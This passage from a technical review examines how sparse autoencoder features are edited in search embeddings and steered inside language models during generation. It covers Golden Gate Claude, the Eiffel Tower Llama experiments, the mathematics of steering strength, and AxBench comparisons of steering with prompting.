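O'Neill and colleagues tested this on 50 realistic queries about machine learning and 50 about astronomy. For each query, they set one randomly chosen active feature to zero and activated an unrelated feature with a value between 0 and 5. They retrieved the ten closest papers before and after the edit, then used a language model to identify from both lists, with five options, which feature had gone up or down. For comparison, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change.

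For the same amount of change to the query, SAE edits were more accurate than rewriting, by about 20% where the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original. This is good evidence that editing a feature can shift the results in the direction its label describes. The evidence is weaker for the average feature, because O'Neill and colleagues used only features whose labels had scored above 0.9 on two tests. The comparison also didn't measure whether the new papers were useful, since the judge only had to recognize the change.

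Some edits were extremely strong. Active features in the three main SAEs averaged only about 0.05 to 0.13, so a value of 5 is dozens of times higher than normal. The cosine between the original and edited queries fell rapidly once the change exceeded about 0.1, so a user who wants to adjust a search slightly has a fairly narrow range to work in.

O'Neill and colleagues also edited whole families of features, such as a broad topic and its subtopics. Editing a family was about as accurate as editing a single feature, but it beat rewriting only when the aim was to reduce a topic. This makes sense, since removing a topic means removing all its subtopics, while a search for more of the topic doesn't need all of them.

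Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, tested whether edits could improve the ranking of relevant passages in a collection of 8.8 million. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, then averaged the scores over all queries. A perfect system would score 1, and the original embeddings scored 0.36.

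For each query, Kang and colleagues amplified its strongest feature in the passages known to be relevant. At the highest strength, the score reached 1. This shows a great deal of control but does not make a better search engine, because the edit requires knowing the right answers in advance. Amplifying relevant features in the queries also raised the score at first, but it fell when the edits reached around twice the usual feature values. Kang and colleagues suspect that such strong edits break the embedding.

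They also tried the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?", which has two kinds of answer. Amplifying a feature for employment and wages raised the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Amplifying one for learning and development raised the number of passages about learning from three to five. This is closer to how people might use such edits, because the user chooses a perspective and does not need to know the right answers.

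Replacing embeddings with their SAE reconstructions can make search worse, even when no features are edited. When Kang and colleagues did this, the search score fell from 0.36 to 0.35 with 128 active features and to 0.30 with 32. If an edit leaves out the reconstruction error, the results therefore change because of both the edit and the missing error.

In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences embedded by the search model E5. The SAE had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time, and explained 92.6% of the variance. To edit a query, they set one feature to zero and searched with the decoded result, without adding back the SAE's reconstruction error.

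One query was about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators. After Shin and Kim removed the feature "Industrial Safety", the top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about other rule changes moved up. The shift fits the feature's label, but part of it could come from the 7.4% of the variance that the reconstruction misses. A search with the unedited reconstruction would separate the two effects, but Shin and Kim do not report one.

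Shin and Kim's own measurements make it likely that removing one concept affects others, although they describe the edit as leaving the others unaffected. The average overlap between their feature directions was 0.041, which they consider remarkably low, but random directions in 1,024 dimensions would overlap by about 0.025 on average. The average also doesn't show how much the closest pairs overlap.

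Removal was not always complete either, because setting a feature to zero weakens a concept in the query without excluding documents about it. For a query about a record jump at the Olympic trials, all five top results were about jumping. With the feature "Jumping Activities" set to zero, four of the five were about other records or events, but a sentence about Mike Powell, the world record holder in the long jump, stayed in fourth place. The query still contained other features, such as those for records and athletics, which a sentence about a famous jumper can also match.

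## How are features changed inside a model while it writes?

Lee changed a single vector once, and a decoder then generated a whole sentence from it. Steering instead changes each token's activation at one layer of the model as it generates text, and every later layer uses the changed activation.

Changing a feature affects the scores for the next token. Later tokens also draw on the altered activations of earlier ones, and the words already written make related words more likely. Once a steered model has written "As a suspension bridge, I", even an unsteered model continuing the text would probably stay on the subject. A text autoencoder's decoder also uses the words it has already written, but the edited vector stays the same throughout. With steering, each new token has a new activation, and the same change can affect some activations more than others.

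### Clamping one feature

Clamping works like Lee's SAE intervention, but it edits the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues run the model up to a chosen layer, encode a token's activation with the SAE and set one feature to a fixed value *v*. They then decode the edited list of feature values, add back the reconstruction error and pass the result to the next layer. They do this for every token, including those in the user's prompt.

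Setting a feature to *v* moves the activation along the feature's direction by *v* minus the feature's current value, so the distance varies between tokens. If *v* is 10, the activation moves by 10 at a token where the feature is inactive and by 6 at a token where its value is already 4.

Templeton and colleagues express *v* as a multiple of the feature's highest value in the SAE's training data, and mostly tried multiples from −10 to 10. The encoder never returns a negative value, but a researcher can set one to push the activation the opposite way. The team usually had to go beyond the observed range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while clamping raises only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically wrote nonsense, such as a single token repeated indefinitely.

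### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature from the SAE with 34 million features. Nearly all of its highest values occur on references to the bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge and descriptions in other languages, and more weakly to similar landmarks. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature at ten times its maximum value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

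In May 2024 Anthropic put a steered version of its model online for 24 hours. According to the company's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended that a user spend $10 on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The researchers had not retrained the model or told it to play a part.

Two of Templeton and colleagues' other experiments suggest that clamping can do more than make a model repeat certain words. One feature is active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model report an error in code that had none. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. With a slightly different prompt, the model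 also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the prompt's details.

Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. The researchers clamped it at five times its maximum activation and asked the model about a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Clamping the feature seems to have changed how the model interpreted the code, which led to the wrong answer.

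These experiments are also a useful test of the labels, because the researchers named each feature from texts where it was active, then clamped it in texts where it was not. But they chose the examples, so the results don't show how often clamping works.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to repeat the demonstration with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a different landmark. In an SAE for layer 15 of the model's 32 layers, he found one clear Eiffel Tower feature, with a highest recorded value of 4.77. He first steered the model by adding *α* times the feature's unit-length direction to every activation at that layer.

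Finding a good *α* was difficult. When he asked the model who it was, *α* = 8 produced an answer that it was a large metal structure, and *α* = 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, *α* = 8 had no obvious effect, and *α* = 11 produced a clear mention of the tower. Values above 20 nearly always broke the text, yet ten times this feature's maximum would be about 48.

To compare strengths systematically, Louapre borrowed three scores from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any one of them is zero. He added three cheaper measures:

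- how improbable the answer is according to the unsteered model
- the fraction of three-token sequences that are repeats
- whether the answer contains "Eiffel"

He then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction following dropped sharply. Above 10, the answers became strings such as "E E E E" and no longer mentioned the tower. The best strength was 8.5. Activations at layer 15 typically have a length of about 15, so the best change was a little over half as long as the activation.

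On 400 new prompts, this setting averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score, which averages the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer, was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the tower. An answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one criterion.

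Clamping the feature at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 raised the concept score without lowering the others. Louapre suggests that clamping avoids overshooting when the feature is already active, and that it may also counteract features that suppress the tower. The second explanation is doubtful if he used the usual procedure, because feature values are never negative and clamping at 8.5 therefore never moves an activation further than adding 8.5 does. AxBench had found clamping less effective than addition on Google's Gemma models, so the advantage may not carry over to other models.

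He also reduced repetition by lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour likely tokens more strongly, and by penalizing tokens it had already used. These changes improved fluency, but they only address a side effect of the steering and would affect an unsteered model's writing too.

Steering more features barely helped. Louapre found 19 Eiffel Tower features in seven layers and tuned the strengths of two of them together, then eight. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, the concept score fell slightly, and the overall score hardly changed. This may be because the features largely duplicate one another, or because the scores were so noisy that the search missed better strengths.

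### Why too much strength breaks the text

Louapre's three ranges have a fairly simple mathematical explanation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the steered vector goes straight to the output layer. Adding *α* of a steering vector then raises the score of each token *z* by *α* times a constant *m_z*. If the token's original probability is *p_z*, its new probability is

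$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z\, e^{\alpha m_z}}{\sum_{k} p_k\, e^{\alpha m_k}}$$

Suppose only three tokens are possible, and the vector favours "tower" most, "Paris" less and "business" not at all:

| Strength *α* | "business" (*m* = 0) | "Paris" (*m* = 1) | "tower" (*m* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 53.0% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 13.9% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 2.6% | 97.0% |

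"Paris" belongs to the theme, but as steering gets stronger, its probability rises and then falls because "tower" takes a larger share. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern and only those with the highest *m* keep becoming more likely. Moderate steering therefore favours a range of related words, while strong steering favours only one or two, which the model repeats.

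The best strength also depends on the prompt, which determines the original probabilities. If "tower" starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, it needs a higher strength to appear. This fits Louapre's experience with his two questions. The researchers found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. Their vectors were differences between average activations with and without a concept, but the formula applies to any vector added just before the output. If the vector is added at a middle layer, the formula is only a rough guide, since later layers can transform the change.

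The effect of steering depends on the target as well as the prompt. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, using vectors that combine many features. Stronger steering produced more questions of the intended kind, but the writing got worse at lower strengths for questions about causes or evidence than for the other kinds.

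No single unit of strength works everywhere. Multiples of a feature's maximum do not transfer well, since Anthropic used ten times the maximum and Louapre's best value was less than twice the maximum. Louapre could not explain the difference. Perhaps the bridge feature's maximum is small compared with Claude's activations, whereas the maximum of Louapre's feature, 4.77, is almost a third of the typical activation length in layer 15 of Llama. Setting strength as a fraction of the activation's length avoids this problem, but doesn't account for models being more sensitive to some directions than others. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* instead describes raising the strength until the model's loss has increased by 0.5. At that point, the probability the model gives the correct next token has fallen by about 40% on a typical token. This method limits the change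 more in sensitive directions, but still sets one strength for all prompts.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Adjusting the steering strength cannot make the wrong feature produce the intended text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is active on the word "primary". Moderate steering did not make the model write "primary". Strong steering made it write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". Later layers use this feature to identify the word the model has just read and predict what usually follows.

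A feature in layer 22 worked much better. It makes the word "hair" more likely, and at a suitable strength the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. Both scores use a list *ℓ* of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, according to vocabulary projection. For the input score, they take 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and collect the most active token from each in a set *T*. The score is the share of these tokens that are also in *ℓ*:

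$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest feature value present. They find the token in *ℓ* that ranks highest among the model's predictions, and call its rank *r* and its probability *p*. With a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, the score is

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

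In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 lowers the output score by only 1%, so the score is almost the same as the increase in the probability of one expected token. The "primary" feature scored 0.82 for input and 0.000005 for output, and the "hair" feature scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output.

Of 6,800 randomly chosen features in two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. The few features with both often made the model write a word that goes with the expected one. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

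Removing features with low output scores improved the average result. Without a filter, the steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from *ℓ* on average. With only the features that scored at least 0.9, they contained 1.1 to 1.4. This test partly repeats the selection, since both count the same tokens. The AxBench scores give a more independent check:

| Gemma 2 9B, AxBench score out of 2 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
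|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's original figures. Their filter raised the score to 1.9 times that of their own unfiltered run in layer 20, and 1.2 times in layer 31, by dropping features that steer badly. Anyone who wants to steer with a concept whose feature was dropped has to find another feature for it.

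The filter may also reject some useful features. None of the top ten tokens that Neuronpedia lists as promoted by Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature, which include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", is clearly connected with the tower. The feature's output score would probably be low, yet steering with it made the model write about the tower. Features in the middle layers generally scored low on both measures. They may work through later layers, which vocabulary projection skips.

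*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, ranking features by how closely their activity matches a behaviour and taking the top ones was not the best way to choose features for steering. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe (a simple detector for the behaviour) steered about as well as the top-ranked ones.

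### Building a vector from its measured effects

SAE-targeted steering starts by measuring what a steering vector does to the text. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* compared texts generated with and without a vector added at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers fed both sets of texts back through the model, recorded the SAE's feature values at the same layer, and averaged them over all tokens. The difference between the two averages is the vector's effect *y*, with one number for each of 16,384 features. It describes the text the model wrote, which may activate quite different features from the one the researchers changed.

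One feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another feature is active on "say" and increased the activation of a feature for "hello".

The researchers collected 50,000 steering vectors and their effects, then trained a linear formula to predict the effect of any vector *x*:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

Each column of *M* corresponds to one feature, and *b* contains the average effects that occur whichever vector one adds. To promote feature *j*, the method uses

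$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|}$$

and scales *s* to length 1. The first term is column *j*, which is the direction with the largest predicted effect on that feature. The second points towards the common side effects, so subtracting it should reduce them.

The training data partly account for side effects on other features, although the first term appears to ignore them. The researchers had set each vector's strength at the point where it raised the loss by 0.5. A vector that disturbed many features reached that limit at a low strength, so it had little effect on the target feature. The formula therefore learned to favour directions that can raise the target a lot before they damage the text. This may be why it beat the calculation of an ideal feature effect that did badly on London.

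For each of nine goals, such as anger or weddings, a language model rated short continuations of "I think" for the intended content and for coherence. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each method, SAE-targeted steering averaged 0.36, the feature's own direction 0.13, and a difference between average activations 0.22. For London, the feature's own direction scored 0.006. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the averages were closer, at 0.34, 0.22 and 0.25 in the same order, and the difference of averages scored highest on four goals.

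Part of the advantage may come from how the judge rates text. Subtracting the common side effects, with no target feature, raised the coherence rating from about 0.64 to 0.72, but it also filled the text with proper nouns, which the judge may have mistaken for coherence.

### Optimizing features by gradient

In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) adjust features separately for each text. They work with the features of queries, the vectors that determine which other tokens a token draws information from. Each attention head has its own queries, so they trained a small SAE for each head in a middle layer. For each kind of output they wanted, they averaged the feature lists of known examples to get a prototype *c_k*.

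The model first writes an ordinary answer. The method encodes its queries as a feature list *z* and estimates how well *z* matches the target *T*:

$$P_T = \frac{e^{-\|z - c_T\|^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\|z - c_k\|^2}}$$

It then takes small steps that raise log *P_T*, decodes the adjusted list, puts the new queries back into the layer and continues the calculation. Working out the gradient shows what each step does:

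$$\nabla_z \log P_T = 2\Big(c_T - \sum_k P_k\, c_k\Big)$$

Each step moves the feature list towards the target prototype and away from the average of all prototypes, with each prototype weighted by how well it currently matches the list. The steps shrink as the match to the target improves, so the method largely sets the edit strength automatically. With only two prototypes, every step has the same direction as the difference between them, so the gradient determines only how far the list moves along a fixed steering vector.

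This may explain why the gradient method improved only slightly on a fixed vector in one test, where models had to find short, safe or long paths through a grid. With Qwen3 4B, the gradient method's success rates on the three tasks were 55.5%, 15.2% and 8.4%, compared with 54.8%, 14.2% and 8.2% for a fixed vector built from the same features. Optimizing the queries directly, without an SAE, gave 54.0%, 14.8% and 7.8%.

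The difference was larger when Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered feedback on computer programs towards one of six levels of thinking, such as "remember" or "analyze". GPT-4o identified the intended level in 25.4% of outputs from the gradient method, 21.1% from the version without an SAE, and 17.1% from the fixed vector. Random guessing would give 16.7%. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, using only the version without an SAE.

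## Does changing features work better than prompting or other methods?

The simplest way to make a language model write about a concept is to ask it to. Louapre found that asking a model to write about the Eiffel Tower worked much better than steering it towards the concept. He tested only this one concept, but he took his scoring method from AxBench, a benchmark that makes the same kind of comparison for hundreds of concepts.

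### How AxBench scores a method

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two tasks: detecting a concept in a text, and steering a model to write about it. It uses two layers in each of two Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each layer, it takes 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia. Typical concepts are "biographical information about a person" and "references to rental services and associated equipment".

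For the methods that learn from examples, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 texts that contain the concept, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers without it. The detection test adds harder cases, which use a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher reading to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

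For the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, picked the best one for each concept using five of the instructions, and reported the results on the other five. GPT-4o mini rated each answer for the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*), on the scale from 0 to 2 that Louapre later borrowed. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which a single zero reduces to zero:

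$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Wu and colleagues print several answers to a request to explain natural selection, where the concept to add was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences:

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model: compares natural selection to an artist at work on a sculpture | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
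| SAE steering: opens "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praises the participants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Another steering method, set too weak: explains it through children in a playground | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a plain average, a method could score well without steering. An ordinary answer without the concept would get 0, 2 and 2. Those scores average 1.33, the same as the SAE's answer, but their harmonic mean is 0.

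### The results

Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with several methods that need examples. Difference in means steers with the difference between the model's average activations on text with the concept and on text without it. A linear probe learns a direction that separates the two kinds of text. ReFT-r1, their own method, trains a single direction both to separate the texts and to make the model more likely to write the examples that contain the concept. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune the model with little compute, LoRA by training small additions to its weights and LoReFT by training a small edit to its activations. For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept in every answer.

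| Method | Detection, average | Steering, average | Steering: 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | – | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
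| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

An answer with no zero scores between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.165 means that only 8 to 17% of the SAE-steered answers had no zero, compared with 45 to 89% of the prompted ones. Prompting also beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win.

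ReFT-r1 and SAE steering both add a single direction at a single layer, but ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high. Using only one direction therefore doesn't explain the SAE's low score. Either the SAE's directions were worse for steering, or Wu and colleagues chose the wrong ones because they relied on the labels.

The detection results suggest that the labels were often at fault. With the labelled feature, the SAE scored 0.695, compared with 0.914 for a classifier that only counts words (though GPT-4o mini's writing habits may have made word counts unusually informative). Wu and colleagues then used the examples to find the feature that best separated the texts for each concept. This raised the SAE's detection score to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable feature under another label, but steering did not improve. The gap between detection and steering was larger for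 the linear probe, which was among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering. Arad and colleagues later found a similar difference between features that detect a word and features that produce it.

A wrong label is especially damaging in AxBench. If a feature labelled "rental services" really represents vehicles, steering with it could make the model write fluently about vehicles and still get a zero for the concept. Wu and colleagues accept that their result partly reflects Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

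### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these labels with ones that people had written. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and compared each feature's activity with the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". A feature predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They measured the match with a variant of the F1 score:

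$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = 999\,\frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

*TP* is the number of posts that have the tag and activate the feature, *FP* the number that activate the feature but lack the tag, and *FN* the number that have the tag but don't activate the feature. The share of posts with the tag is *π*. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10, so each false positive counts ten times as much as a false negative. Jørgensen and Hansen believe this weighting helps because users often leave out tags for topics they mention only in passing. It also favours a high threshold, so the match depends on posts where the feature is active often.

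They dropped tags with too few posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. To steer the model, they clamped each feature at 20 strengths and had the model respond to 20 instructions at each strength.

On several forums, the overall score was about the same as AxBench's LoRA result for this model, around 0.6. Prompting still scored higher. On the concept rating alone, steering scored nearly as high as prompting, so most of the remaining gap comes from relevance and fluency. In one example, with the "alcohol" feature raised, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. In another, with the "China" feature raised, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero.

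Several changes could explain the improvement over AxBench. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen understood it to use the same strength throughout, and so present their separate strength for each feature as one of the changes. The actual, smaller difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen used 15 answers instead of five to choose each strength, which makes the choice less noisy. Clamping is also an unlikely explanation, since it averaged 0.088 in AxBench, compared with 0.165 for addition.

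A control experiment suggests that the gain comes from the features and labels rather than the steering procedure. Jørgensen and Hansen used their own procedure to steer with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, and got scores close to AxBench's. They then restored the old Neuronpedia labels to the features their method had selected. These features still steered better than the random ones, so part of the gain comes from picking good features, whatever their labels.

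Making the SAEs sparser and filtering features by output score mattered less. Jørgensen and Hansen's main SAEs had only about ten active features per token, but less sparse ones steered about as well. Filtering helped modestly, whereas a similar filter nearly doubled Arad and colleagues' score in one layer. Jørgensen and Hansen set a much lower threshold, and matching features to tags may already have removed many that steer badly.

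The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it looks. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and it might have been higher on Stack Exchange tags. These tags are short, familiar topics, and prompting scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's labels. The method also picks the tags that the dictionary matches best, and a user who wants a different topic may find no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good steering with Llama 3.1 8B and its public SAEs.

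### Do more interpretable features steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE types and six sparsity levels. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, based on how well labels predict when its features are active, and an average steering score from AxBench's procedure. They ranked the SAEs by each score and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of SAE pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree.

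The coefficient was 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at about 50 active features, and there was no clear link at 500 or more. This is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's finding on sparsity, although they regard the two as contrasting, because sparse and dense SAEs can steer equally well even if interpretability predicts steering only among the sparse ones. The coefficient also compares whole SAEs, so it can't be used to predict which of two features in the same dictionary will steer better.

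For that choice, Wang and colleagues propose a test that ignores labels. They amplify one feature and measure the change in the model's confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities *p_j* of its *k* most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

Features that change *C_k* most, in either direction, are the candidates for steering. On Gemma 2 9B, choosing features this way raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 when choosing by output score. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 52.5% over choosing by output score, but the gain is about 30% when calculated from the average scores they list for the three models. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which would raise the score a little even if the ranking were useless.

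After this selection, they report, the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears (coefficient −0.07). But this coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the final steering score, so it doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features. An SAE that already steered well has less room to improve, so a more interpretable SAE could gain less from selection and still steer better.

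### What counts as equal strength?

AxBench compares methods with each set to its own best strength, which suits a user choosing a tool. A researcher who wants to know whether two edits have different effects needs to hold their strength equal, and there is more than one way to do that.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much the choice matters. They took pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and used a fixed group of features to make the model switch between "is" and "are". They built each edit twice from the same feature directions, once with the SAE encoder's values and once with values from a least-squares fit. They then rescaled the second edit to match the first, either in total length or in its effect on the next-token probabilities. The measure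 of effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$K = \sum_z p_z \log \frac{p_z}{p'_z}$$

Here *p_z* is the probability of token *z* before the edit and *p′_z* its probability afterwards.

On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's edit made the model prefer the intended verb in 175 cases. When the edits were matched in length, the second edit failed in 11 of those cases and succeeded in one other. When they were matched in effect, both edits gave the same verb every time. The edits therefore appear slightly different or equivalent depending on whether equal strength means equal length or equal effect.

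Matching the effect did not always bring the edits closest together. In a small test with "himself" and "herself" on 24 inputs, the average remaining gap was 0.085 when Zhang and colleagues matched total length, 0.047 when they matched effects, and 0.012 when they matched length separately at each token. Matching effects also uses the outputs that the researcher wants to compare, so it may hide part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic.

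The comparison included only SAE edits. A prompt has no steering vector whose length could be matched, so comparing prompting with SAE edits at equal strength would require measuring strength from the outputs.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. The AxBench scores fit this explanation. Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE's stayed at about 0.16 to 0.17. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones follow instructions better, so the gap may have widened since.

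Prompting has another advantage in AxBench, because the prompt describes the concept in the same words that the judge uses. If a feature's label is wrong, SAE steering fails but prompting is unaffected. However, the tuning favoured steering, because each steering method could use the best of 14 strengths, while prompting had one generated instruction and no strength to adjust.

Prompting is a fair baseline for someone who just wants a certain kind of text, since they have no reason to ignore these advantages. Difference in means is a better baseline for judging the directions themselves, because it also adds one vector at one layer. The SAE scores 0.165 and difference in means scores 0.239, a much smaller gap than the one between the SAE and prompting, and it nearly disappears in the later layer of each model. Difference in means also needs examples of every concept, while an SAE provides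 thousands of directions after one round of training.

More elaborate SAE methods can beat ordinary steering vectors, sometimes narrowly. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas applied AxBench's scores to their six levels of thinking, and their method scored highest on five. For "understand", it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for the version without an SAE and 0.752 for a simple difference of averages. For "evaluate", their method and the version without an SAE were almost equal, at 1.399 and 1.389.

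SAE steering has also beaten prompting on the narrow task of generating a given kind of question. Morise compared his steering vectors with an instruction in the prompt for seven kinds of question. On Gemma 2 9B, steering produced the intended kind more often for five of the seven, even with a strict limit on how far fluency and format could decline. But he built his vectors from more than 10,000 example questions of each kind and reported the best of 34 combinations of settings. A prompt with a few of the same examples might have done better than an instruction alone.

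Prompting did better in a broader test. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with several families of steering methods on three models. One task was to make answers obey a simple rule, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding commas or ending with "Hope this helps!" Another was to decide whether to use a software tool, ask the user for missing information or decline. Prompting was better than every steering method at following the rules and at completing the next step after a decision. The next step matters because steering can improve a model's decisions while making it worse at acting on them. On Qwen3 8B, one steering method made slightly better decisions than prompting (42.0% against 40.5%) but succeeded in fewer follow-ups (16.3% against 24.5%). That method used a direction from principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, so the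 figures illustrate a risk of steering in general, not a result for SAEs.

### How reliable is the judge?

In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the steering prompts and the positive training examples, and then rated the answers. This could favour methods that express a concept the way GPT-4o mini would. SAEs don't learn from its examples, so they would benefit least. The instruction rating also measures only whether an answer is on topic, so a confident but false explanation of natural selection could get full marks. The benchmark can therefore miss some of the harm that steering does.

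Jørgensen and Hansen found errors in the other direction. With a feature for ornithology raised, the model described Walt Disney as a plain, mousy bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave this 0 for the concept and 1 each for relevance and fluency, so the overall score was 0. With a 2 for the concept, the overall score would have been 1.2. In another case, steering towards Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge again did not detect the concept. Because a single zero makes the overall score zero, such mistakes can lower a method's average considerably if they are common.

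Another heavily steered answer in the AxBench examples also has odd ratings. It describes picnics, laughter and gratitude and never mentions natural selection, yet its printed ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction. The example before it has the same ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than a failure of the judge.

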